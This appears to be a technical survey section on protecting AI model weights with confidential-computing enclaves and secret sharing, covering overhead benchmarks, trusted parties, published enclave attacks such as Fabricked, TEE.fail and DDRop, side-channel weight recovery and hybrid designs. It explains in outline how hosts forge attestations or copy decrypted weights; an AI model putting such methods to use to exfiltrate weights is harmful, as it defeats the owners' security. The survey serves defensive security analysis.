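Large models need several GPUs, which exchange activations over fast links called NVLink. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt these links, so Chrapek and colleagues describe sending the data through the host over encrypted connections, which is much slower. Hopper also has a mode that gives one customer a whole group of GPUs and treats the links between them as private. Other customers can't access the links in this mode, but anyone who taps them can read the traffic.

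Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic and support confidential mode across up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines on one eight-GPU machine, each with access to only its own pair of GPUs. Data travelled between paired GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second, compared with about 11 from a virtual machine to a GPU.

The host still runs the program that divides the GPUs among customers and sets the routes between the GPUs. The attestation covers neither this program nor the routes, so the owner has to trust the host to set them correctly.

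Eight B300 GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion weights at 16 bits each, with some room left for activations. A larger model would have to span several machines, and there is much less evidence about that setup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of links between accelerators out of their paper, and the speed tests below all used a single machine.

### Measured overhead

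The table compares each system's throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second, with and without protection.

| Study | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU with SGX | 5–6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU with TDX | 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15–17% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, default software | 13–28% when busy, 1% under light load |
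| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s, adjusted software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, default software | 34–39% |

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym report speed gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models. They divide by the lower, protected speed, so the losses relative to ordinary speed are 15 and 17 percent. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token.

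Not all of these studies are independent. Intel provided hardware and funding to the ETH group. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells inference in TEEs, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is by employees of the vendor Confidential.ai. NVIDIA measured up to 98 percent of normal speed in its own tests. The Phala and Confidential.ai studies also report large losses with default software, which makes their better results easier to believe.

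In confidential mode, the GPU's calculations take almost no extra time. Yin and Wang measured a 0.2 percent difference in matrix multiplication on a B300. Most of the overhead comes from traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. When they ran a 9-billion-weight model, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of generation. That adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds, and measured throughput fell by a third. Bundling the instructions avoids most of this delay.

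To save time, the default software also copies results while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode the copying can't overlap with the GPU's work as intended, so this feature adds work. Yin and Wang turned it off with one setting, which raised the speed of a 27-billion-weight model from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. A new loading program cut the time to load a 120-billion-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

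Differences in software probably explain much of the variation in the table, though Wang and colleagues didn't investigate what caused the losses they measured. Using several chips can add overhead that is harder to remove. When Chrapek and colleagues ran a model across two CPUs, TDX lost 12 to 24 percent, and SGX's overhead reached 230 percent. On Blackwell, encryption reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 percent.

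Even a loss of 39 percent is far smaller than the slowdown under MPC. TEEs are also fast enough for training. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent when training models of about 40 billion weights on eight GPUs. An owner could therefore use TEEs to protect the weights from the start of training, which MPC can't yet do for models of this size.

### Who the owner still has to trust

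A TEE prevents the cloud administrator, the hypervisor and the storage system from reading the weights, but the owner still depends on several other parties.

| Trusted party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Makers of the CPU and GPU | A flaw exposes protected memory, or a leaked signing key lets someone fake an enclave |
| Authors of the chips' firmware | An error or a back door opens the boundary from inside |
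| Attestation services | They approve altered firmware or fail to revoke a stolen key |
| Authors of the software in the enclave | The program copies the weights out, or a bug lets an attacker do so |
| Whoever builds that software | The finished program contains code that isn't in the source |
| Administrators of the key service | They release the key to the wrong program |
| Whoever guards the building | An attacker opens the machine and tampers with the hardware |

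A failure by any one of these parties may expose the whole model. An MPC server depends on many of the same parties, but a back door in its firmware exposes only that server's shares, unless the other servers have the same back door.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* confirms several entries in the table: confidential computing doesn't protect against physical attacks, side channels, vulnerable code in the virtual machine or a compromised administrator of the key service. Users also have to trust the host to keep the machine running, since it can switch the machine off at any time.

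The last row is the biggest problem for an owner who places a model in a partner's building, because the partner guards the hardware. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it shows which software is running but can't show who has opened the case.

### Hiding prompts and hiding weights

Most commercial services that use TEEs for AI advertise protection for users' data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the AI company Cohere uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from itself and from cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so that auditors can check whether it logs or leaks prompts.

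*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as smaller providers that advertise TEEs, and reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. In these services, the user's software can check an attestation before sending an encrypted prompt, which only the program in the TEE can read. Public logs of the attestations let auditors check later which program ran on a given day.

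These checks don't protect the weights, which the host can copy if the provider loads them from an unencrypted disk. To protect them too, the owner has to encrypt the weights and control the key.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security built an early system for protecting weights from the host. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a lender who leases a model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. An SGX enclave hides the weights from the borrower, reports how much the borrower uses the model, and contains an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The developers said the system wasn't necessarily ready for deployment, because it ran on CPUs and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

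Chip makers and security companies now offer designs for the same purpose. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for running proprietary models on customers' own infrastructure. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for specifying where a customer may decrypt a model. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that the key service first sends the enclave a single-use random number. The attestation must include this number, so the host can't reuse an old attestation. The owner can also withdraw permission later, though an enclave that already has the key could presumably keep running unless its program checks again.

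OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two clouds. The public demonstration is weaker evidence because it runs both sides in one ordinary program with made-up attestations, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware.

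No large AI laboratory appears to have reported that it runs its most valuable models in TEEs to protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper describes a design but doesn't state that Anthropic uses it. Laboratories may have reasons not to publish such details, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't use TEEs this way.

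## How enclaves have been broken

A dishonest host can get weights out of an enclave in two ways. It can read the protected memory after the owner's key service has released the key, or it can fake an attestation so that the key service sends the key to a program the host controls. Researchers have demonstrated both on current AMD and Intel servers. Their attacks mostly target the CPU, but they can still steal a model that runs on a GPU, because the weights first pass through the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

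### Control of the host's software

A cloud provider already controls the software around an enclave, so attacks that require only this control are the greatest threat to its customers. The provider can carry them out without physical access and repeat them on every server it owns.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) broke AMD's SEV-SNP. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the motherboard firmware that runs when a server starts. SEV-SNP is designed to be secure even then, because it relies on a small secure processor inside the chip that runs only AMD's firmware. At startup, this processor sets up a table that records who may access each 4-kilobyte page of memory. Encryption hides the contents of a page, but only the table stops the host from overwriting it.

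The secure processor writes the table to memory over the chip's internal network, called Infinity Fabric, and the motherboard firmware configures part of that network. Researchers at ETH Zurich altered the firmware to divert these writes, so the table was never set up properly. The secure processor still reported success, and the host could then change the table freely.

They used this in two tests. In the first, the host let a virtual machine start normally and pass attestation, then switched it into debug mode, in which the secure processor decrypts memory at the host's request. The switch took 1.6 milliseconds on average over 1,006 experiments, and the virtual machine couldn't detect it. If Alder hosts a model, he can therefore wait for the key service to release the key and then copy the decrypted weights. In the second test, the host started an altered program and replaced its measurement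 with that of the approved program. Every attempt produced an attestation with a genuine AMD signature and a false measurement.

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD published its advisory in April 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, released patches for Zen 3 to Zen 5 processors. The researchers couldn't test Intel's TDX for a similar flaw because Intel doesn't document how it checks the memory routing. Google's Project Zero found no such weakness in an earlier review of TDX, but also complained about the lack of documentation.

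StackWarp, an attack by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, also targets SEV-SNP from the host's software. It corrupts the pointer a program uses to keep track of its working memory. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that this let the host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine and recover a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released updates for most affected processors in 2025. The researchers advise operators to consider temporarily switching off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, for especially sensitive virtual machines.

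Infinity Fabric has remained a weak point. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the secure processor write values the attacker chose. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that redirects the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass even though important protections are missing, and the host can again read memory and forge attestations.

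The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both Mior and Skyfall, an attack that doesn't involve memory routing. *SKYFALL* explains that privileged software can recover data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. The attack relies partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks.

Patches have closed some of these routes, but an owner can't rule out others. SEV-SNP was vulnerable to Fabricked for at least the eight months between the researchers' report and AMD's advisory, and anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it.

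### Encryption that repeats itself

SGX on personal computers supported up to 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs more than 270 times as much. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts memory this way.

Suppose a memory cell can hold only 0 or 1, which encrypt to K7 and Q2. An attacker who sees K7, then Q2, then K7 again can't decrypt them, but knows that the first and last values are equal. If the attacker also knows that the program always starts with a 0, they can read all three. A real block of memory can hold far more values, but cryptographic programs often choose from a short list, and the attacker can compile a dictionary of the ciphertexts for those values.

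An attacker can see the ciphertexts by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. In WireTap, a 2025 attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer to build such a dictionary for SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended this attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built the equipment for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had estimated its price at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system.

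Chuang and colleagues extracted the keys behind Intel's attestations from fully patched machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign an attestation for any program on any computer, even one without an enclave, so they don't need physical access to the machine where the owner wants the model to run. Alder could buy one server, extract its key at home and use it to deceive every owner whose key service accepts any genuine Intel chip.

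TEE.fail also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation without attacking the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, according to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's attestation, they presented an attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. They then ran a language-model application without enclave protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

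AMD's latest processors can hide ciphertexts from the host's software but not from an interposer. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine on one of these processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel gave the same reason and told the researchers that a microcode update couldn't change the encryption engine in existing processors.

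### Memory that is out of date

Server enclaves also don't check that the data they read from memory is current, a property researchers call freshness. Suppose a protected cell holds 7 and the processor overwrites it with 9. If the 9 never reaches memory, the cell still holds a correctly encrypted 7, and the processor accepts it as the latest value.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to build an interposer that drops selected memory writes. The attacker has to control the host's software and visit the server once, for a few minutes, to install the device. After that, they can run the attack entirely in software.

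Unlike TEE.fail, which only reads memory, DDRop changes what the memory holds. An earlier attack, Battering RAM, did this on DDR4 servers, using a device that cost less than 50 euros to redirect memory accesses and gain control of protected memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDR5's redesigned commands block that method, and that DDRop is the first attack to change memory contents on DDR5. DDRop also runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which a careful operator might notice.

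On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used lost writes to corrupt the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can access. A virtual machine they controlled could then reach any address on the server. They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings, so the victim's attestation still looked normal. They also launched their own virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a trusted one.

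TDX has an optional stronger mode, called cryptographic integrity, which stops an attacker from tampering with a virtual machine that uses a different encryption key from their own. It would have prevented the debug attack, but not the forged measurement, because there the attacker tampers only with their own virtual machine. In the stronger mode, Alder couldn't use DDRop to copy a model's weights from the owner's virtual machine, but he could start his own program, pass it off as the approved one and ask the key service for the key.

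SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited. Both companies acknowledged the findings and said the attack was outside their threat models.

### A genuine attestation from another machine

An attestation alone doesn't show that the enclave it describes is at the other end of the connection. Some protocols try to ensure this by combining attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections.

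In 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that this combination can fail. A client checks the attestation of an honest server, but an attacker silently redirects the connection, and the client encrypts its data for a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The flaw is rated high severity. A working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on attestation.

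The attack threatens users who send private prompts more directly than it threatens weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, only the attested enclave can decrypt the key service's reply, so Alder gains nothing by diverting it. An owner lacks this protection if their key service only checks the attestation and then sends the key over the open connection. Even the reference design fails if an attacker steals the enclave's private key or can forge the attestation, as in TEE.fail.

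TEE.fail describes a similar problem with a borrowed GPU attestation. The attestation came from a genuine GPU with genuine firmware, but that GPU wasn't in the computer doing the work.

### Working out weights from side effects

Some attacks recover information about a neural network through side channels, such as repeated ciphertexts, the order in which a program accesses memory, or the time each instruction takes. They work without reading the network's memory in plaintext or forging anything.

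In 2024, *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues) exploited the encryption in AMD's SEV, which produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address. The host's software could see the ciphertext in memory and record each time two successive writes to an address left it unchanged. A neural network keeps overwriting the same addresses with intermediate results that depend on its weights, so this record contains information about the weights.

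The record doesn't contain enough information to recover every weight, so Yuan and colleagues trained a second neural network that takes such a record and directly produces weights for a new model that does the same task. The attacker needs to know the type of input and task, but doesn't need to know the victim model's architecture or send the model any queries. A record of one run is enough if the victim model chooses between two classes, but with more classes the attacker needs at least one run per class.

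Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, with 77 to 97 percent accuracy on test data. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50 percent, so a copy with 77 percent accuracy is rather rough. The attacked networks included well-known types such as ResNet, and their tasks included recognising objects in photographs and diagnosing chest X-rays. Networks of this kind typically have millions of weights.

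AMD's ciphertext hiding should block this attack from software. Yuan and colleagues point out that tapping the memory would expose the same leak in any enclave whose encryption repeats. TEE.fail has since shown that tapping the memory is affordable on Intel servers too, but it recovered cryptographic keys and didn't try to copy a neural network.

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered model weights from an SGX enclave. The attack requires full control of the operating system but not physical access. The operating system can interrupt an enclave after every instruction and see which pages of memory it has used. Many activation functions compute an exponential, and common code for this takes different paths depending on the size of the input.

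For example, suppose the program multiplies the user's input by a secret weight and switches paths when the product reaches 88. If the switch happens when the attacker raises the input to 44, the weight must be 2. The real attack also has to account for the other inputs and for a constant that the network adds.

Spielman and colleagues recovered all the first-layer weights of a test network that had only 11 inputs. The average error was below 1 percent after about 20 queries per weight. With 55 queries, the results were accurate to more than five decimal places. They could recover only some weights from deeper layers, and only under certain conditions. Intel leaves it to developers to write programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

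Spielman and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover it from SGX by timing each instruction as the network runs. Different types of layer use different parts of the program, which have recognisable timing patterns. The attacker must know which software library the model uses. Across three common libraries, the attack recovered the architecture with 93.6 to 97.3 percent accuracy. It doesn't recover weights, but it could supply the architecture for an attack that does.

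None of these three studies copied a model with billions of weights, and nobody appears to have published a comparable result for a large language model. Even if Spielman and colleagues' method worked on every layer, it would take 140 billion queries to copy LLaMA-7B, at 20 queries per weight. The method also relies on changing an input gradually, but the user of a language model can only choose from a fixed list of tokens. In addition, the attacks observed programs on CPUs, while large models mostly run on GPUs.

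This is only moderately reassuring, because most attacks on memory and attestation don't depend on the model's size. If Alder can put the virtual machine into debug mode or obtain the decryption key, he gets the exact weights whether there are a million of them or a trillion.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD accept that the interposer attacks work but don't regard them as flaws in their products. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed memory. It points out that it said this in a 2021 paper, and it declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for DDR5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on a method that uses physical access to a motherboard.

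AMD also excludes many side channels. In its bulletin *TDXRay*, AMD says that all the techniques used by TDXRay, a tool that traces the memory accesses of TDX virtual machines, are known, documented and out of scope. An owner who runs a fully updated server can therefore still be exposed to attacks that the vendor does not plan to prevent.

Researchers object that customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, which keeps the servers in its building. The security expert Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could plausibly install an interposer, including technicians, contractors and anyone who handles a server during delivery. They add that law enforcement or a government could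 compel a provider to give access.

Chuang and colleagues find that the gap between vendors' assumptions and actual use is particularly wide in blockchain services. Vendors expect the data centre's operator to protect the hardware, but some of these services let anyone join with any computer that has a valid attestation, wherever it is. The person with the strongest motive to attack the enclave may therefore have physical access to the hardware.

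The vendors' position is defensible for a large cloud data centre, where guards and cameras make it hard to tamper with a server unnoticed. An enclave there keeps out administrators and intruders who have only software access, unless they have an attack like Fabricked. But for an owner who places a model in a partner's building, the vendors have excluded from scope the attack the owner is worried about. The interposer attacks also show that these server enclaves still don't meet RAND's condition of withstanding physical attacks.

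Intel advises customers to find out how well the operator protects its machines, and notes that operators can identify their own machines during attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing such checks, either by verifying that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre or by accepting only processors on an approved list. An approved list makes a key extracted from a server not on the list useless, but it doesn't help if the attacker operates one of the approved machines.

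### What a patch can fix

| Weakness | Exploited by | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware doesn't check that the memory routing is locked | Fabricked | Firmware update |
| The secure processor's writes follow the wrong routing rules | Fabricked | Possibly a new processor |
| The host can corrupt a program's stack pointer | StackWarp | Microcode update |
| The same value gives the same ciphertext | WireTap, TEE.fail, HyperTheft | New encryption hardware; hiding ciphertexts stops only software attackers |
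| Memory has no freshness check | DDRop | New memory protection hardware |
| Two addresses can lead to the same memory | Battering RAM | Intel's integrity mode offers some protection on newer processors |
| Attestation isn't tied reliably to the connection | Relay attack | A new protocol |
| Memory accesses depend on secret values | Recovery of weights from SGX | Rewritten software |

Schlüter and colleagues say that locking the routing and then checking it again is enough to stop their attack, Fabricked. They couldn't tell whether correcting the routing rules themselves would need a new generation of processors, because AMD doesn't publish the hardware details.

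Repeating encryption and missing freshness are harder to remove. SGX on personal computers had better protection, but only for a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that protecting a terabyte this way needs more research, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, developers can make individual programs harder to attack, for instance by mixing changing numbers into sensitive data so that ciphertexts don't repeat. That wouldn't stop DDRop, which works without extracting information from the ciphertext.

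Even when a patch exists, the cloud provider has to install it. Schlüter and colleagues note that vendors have to tell providers about a flaw before they tell the providers' customers, even though a provider may be the attacker. An owner can't update the firmware on Alder's server, but can set the key service to refuse any machine whose attestation shows an older version. This protects weights that the owner hasn't released yet, but not any that Alder already copied by exploiting the flaw before the update.

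## Combining shares with enclaves

A broken enclave exposes the whole model to its host, and colluding servers can rebuild the model from their shares. Combining the two methods can force an attacker to both break the enclaves and win over the operators. But some combinations give the attacker two separate ways to get the model, because they leave the weights, or numbers that reveal them, readable in more places.

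### A share in every enclave

The most direct combination runs the MPC program itself inside enclaves. Suppose Alder has an Intel server and Birch has an AMD server:

1. The owner splits the weights into two additive shares and encrypts each share under its own key.
2. Each server starts an enclave that contains the MPC program, and sends an attestation to the owner's key service.
3. The key service checks the attestations and gives each enclave only the key to its own share.
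4. The enclaves open an encrypted connection to each other and run the model as ordinary MPC servers would.

Under plain MPC, Alder's administrator could read Alder's share. With enclaves, the administrator sees only encrypted memory, so to recover the weights, Alder and Birch would have to collude and each break its own enclave. The weights could still leak if the key service released both keys to the wrong programs, or if a bug in the MPC program exposed both shares.

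The enclaves should be of different makes. *TeeDAO* (2026), a proposal for running services across several types of enclave, argues that the types differ in how they isolate programs, so they are less likely to fail together. It also warns against putting the same readable secret into each enclave, because breaking any one would then expose it. Using different processors helps less if both servers pass their shares to NVIDIA GPUs, since both shares then depend on NVIDIA.

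An attacker has to break both enclaves only if the MPC protocol also withstands malicious servers. Enclaves stop an operator from altering the MPC program, but if Alder breaks its enclave, it can change the program and act as a malicious server. Under a semi-honest protocol, Alder can then use wrong numbers to work out weights while Birch's enclave is still intact.

Nobody appears to have published timings for a language model that runs on shares with every server in an enclave. Such a setup should be about as slow as MPC alone, because enclaves add very little overhead by comparison. But enclaves might rule out some ways of speeding up MPC. For example, Liu and colleagues' fast connections require the network card to read a server's memory directly, which it probably can't do with an enclave's private memory.

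### Signal's key recovery

The messaging service Signal spreads a secret much smaller than model weights across enclaves from several vendors. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SVR3, which lets users who have lost their phones recover a key with a PIN. PINs are easy to guess, so the system has to limit the number of guesses, even by someone who controls the servers.

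SVR3 has three clusters of servers, one using Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, one using AMD SEV-SNP on Google's and one using Nitro on Amazon's. Each cluster creates a random secret for every user. To recover the key, the phone needs a number from all three clusters. It sends each cluster a disguised form of the PIN, which the cluster uses its secret to turn into a random-looking number without learning the PIN or the number. Each cluster counts the attempts and deletes its secret for that user once the user's limit is reached.

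If there are n clusters, each allows u attempts and any t + 1 of them are enough for recovery, an attacker gets at most

⌊nu / (t + 1)⌋

guesses, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a limit of 10 and all three clusters required, that is 10 guesses. If two clusters were enough, it would be 15, because the attacker could spread the attempts over different pairs. Requiring all three makes the service less reliable, which Signal accepts. According to the documentation of Signal's *SecureValueRecovery2*, its developers would rather lose every secret in the system than leak one.

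An attacker who breaks two of the clusters and controls their clouds still can't recover a key. Breaking the third removes the limit on PIN guesses, and a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities. Model weights have no PIN protecting them, so an attacker who broke every cluster holding their shares could reconstruct them without guessing.

Signal runs all three clusters itself. Connell and colleagues considered spreading trust over several organisations, but say that reliable ones are difficult and expensive to find, as the developers of Divvi Up also discovered. Attestation does part of what a second organisation would do. Signal's employees can change the software on the servers, but users' phones check which program is running before they send anything. A model owner could likewise rent enclaves from two clouds instead of persuading an independent organisation to run a server.

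SVR3's security depends on how quickly Signal reacts to new flaws. Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to break all three types of enclave before Signal learns of the first flaw and replaces the affected ones. They reason that vendors patch many flaws quickly. But SEV-SNP was vulnerable to Fabricked for at least eight months, and current hardware has weaknesses that no patch can remove. As Schneier notes, TEE.fail defeated the protections of all three chip makers it targeted. Amazon's Nitro wasn't among its targets, but the attack shows that enclaves from different makers can share a weakness.

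The servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, and a recovery takes 365 milliseconds. The recovery time is a poor guide to the speed of a language model, because the clusters never communicate with each other and each does only a small calculation.

By July 2024, Signal had deployed an initial version to millions of users and was still rolling out the full system. In its newer message backups, by contrast, the user's device generates a 64-character key and never shares it with Signal's servers (jimio, 2025, *Introducing Signal Secure Backups*).

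Companies that guard cryptocurrency keys also put shares in enclaves. Blockdaemon states in its documentation that on Amazon's cloud, the key service releases the keys that decrypt the shares only to attested enclaves. On Microsoft's cloud, all three of Blockdaemon's policy nodes run on SEV-SNP, so a flaw in SEV-SNP could affect all of them.

### Small trusted hardware for the slow steps

Trusted hardware can also make MPC faster by running only the steps that are slow to compute on shares. The shares then stay on ordinary machines, where the operators can read them.

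Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues use enclaves as the dealer in Otak, the system they describe in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*. The owner gives one additive share of the weights to a server on Microsoft's cloud and the other to a server on Amazon's. Before each query, enclaves prepare keys for function secret sharing (FSS), and the servers then answer without the enclaves. The servers also make their triples mostly outside the enclaves, so the enclaves run fewer than 1,300 lines of code. Earlier enclave-based systems needed 15 to 29 times as much code.

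A dealer that reveals its masks to one server can expose the model. Otak therefore gives each server three different makes of enclave, and the enclaves run an MPC protocol among themselves to prepare the function secret sharing (FSS) keys. An attacker who breaks one make learns nothing about the keys.

In tests on networks such as the image model ResNet-32, Otak's computing and network charges were 5.4 to 385 times lower than those of earlier two-server systems. Much of this saving comes from the cryptography, such as replacing garbled circuits with FSS, which reduces the traffic for a ReLU by a factor of 460. Newer systems such as FuseFSS already use FSS, so adding Otak's enclaves to them would mainly make the dealer easier to trust. It might also shorten preparation, because enclaves next to each server could make the keys on site, so a distant dealer would not have to send more than 100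 gigabytes.

Nawaz and colleagues define Otak's security against an attacker who reads one server's ordinary machines and all enclaves of one make at both servers. This definition doesn't cover collusion between the operators, who can add up their shares without touching an enclave. It also doesn't cover an operator who breaks two makes of enclave, learns the masks, and uses the unmasked activations to solve for the weights. The attacker is also assumed to be semi-honest.

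STAMP moves the non-linear functions into trusted hardware. Huang, Hoang and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Lightweight Trusted Hardware* that linear layers took 85 percent of AlexNet's running time without MPC, but only 5 percent with it. Under MPC, the non-linear functions took the other 95 percent, though even a weak chip can compute them easily on plaintext numbers.

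In STAMP, three servers hold replicated shares, and each server has a small security chip similar to those that check a computer's software at startup. The servers compute matrix products on the shares. For a non-linear function, they send the masked input to the chips. The chips share secret keys, so they can remove the mask, compute the function and return new shares. Computing softmax entirely on the chips would take too long, so each chip sends part of the exponential computation to its server's main processor in protected form.

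STAMP was 4 to 63 times faster than two earlier MPC systems, Falcon and AriaNN, over a long-distance network with GPUs and semi-honest servers. Its speedup is largest over long distances because the chips greatly reduce the number of exchanges between servers. This helps an owner who wants the servers far apart. The tests included the small image network ResNet18 and a transformer, but the speedup for a model with billions of weights is unknown.

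Huang, Hoang and colleagues assume that the chips are secure, that at most one server is malicious and that no servers collude. The chips do not stop two servers from pooling their shares. A single compromised chip is probably just as dangerous, because its operator could collect the readable outputs of one linear layer and the inputs of the next, then solve for the weights. The argument for trusting the chips is that they are simple and lack many of the optimisations that have made large processors vulnerable, such as running instructions before knowing whether the program needs them.

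### Masking data for an ordinary GPU

Some systems use one enclave and an ordinary GPU whose memory the host can read. In Slalom, an early example, the enclave masks the data, the GPU does the multiplication, and the enclave then removes the mask's effect from the result.

Suppose the activation is 5 and the weight is 7. The enclave adds a mask of 20 and sends the GPU 25. The GPU returns 25 × 7 = 175, and the enclave subtracts 20 × 7 = 140 to get 35. The GPU never receives the 5, but it holds the 7 unmasked. As Nawaz and colleagues point out, Slalom doesn't hide the weights from the provider.

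Talaria, a system for language models, also lets the cloud read the weights. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run functions such as softmax in the user's enclave, while the cloud's GPU multiplies masked activations by the weights. In their tests, this reduced the proportion of tokens an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5 percent to 1.34 percent. Talaria protects prompts from the cloud and weights from the user.

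Later schemes scramble the weights to hide them from the GPU's owner as well. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weight matrices and keeps the secret order in the enclave, because anyone who learns it can unscramble the weights. The enclave masks each list of activations, shuffles it to match the weights and sends it to the GPU.

Removing the mask is difficult because the enclave needs the mask's product, which is 20 × 7 = 140 in the example. Computing this product for a new mask takes the same multiplication that the GPU was supposed to do for the enclave. An apparent shortcut is to compute the products for about 10 masks at startup and build every later mask by adding random multiples of those masks.

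In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026), Saini, Jiang and Liu showed that this shortcut breaks the scheme even if the enclave works perfectly. Suppose each list has three numbers, and every mask leaves the enclave as a multiple of (1, 1, 2). An attacker who controls the host can feed the enclave a list of zeros and get back, say, (5, 5, 10), which reveals the pattern. The attacker then feeds it (1, 0, 0) and gets (3, 4, 6). Subtracting three times the pattern leaves (0, 1, 0), so the secret order moves the first position to the second.

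With 10 starting masks, the attacker needs at least 10 lists of zeros to learn the pattern, then one query per position to find the order. For one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, this took 14,346 queries and about 6 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion weights took about 100 minutes. The recovered copy of LLaMA-3 8B scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It produced 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

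Using more starting masks, or a random selection of them for each query, only delays the attack. Computing a completely new mask every time would prevent it. But on the researchers' hardware, the first token then took 187 seconds instead of 3.6, which is 52 times longer. (The permanent mask under MPC is safe because the weights it covers never change.)

Saini and colleagues attacked simulations of the protocols. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need the shortcut to run large models, but don't claim that its published version uses it. They also broke a related check in Soter, a system whose enclave detects a GPU that returns false results by mixing test inputs, for which the correct answers are known, into the real data. Soter builds these tests from 10 prepared ones, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify all the other results.

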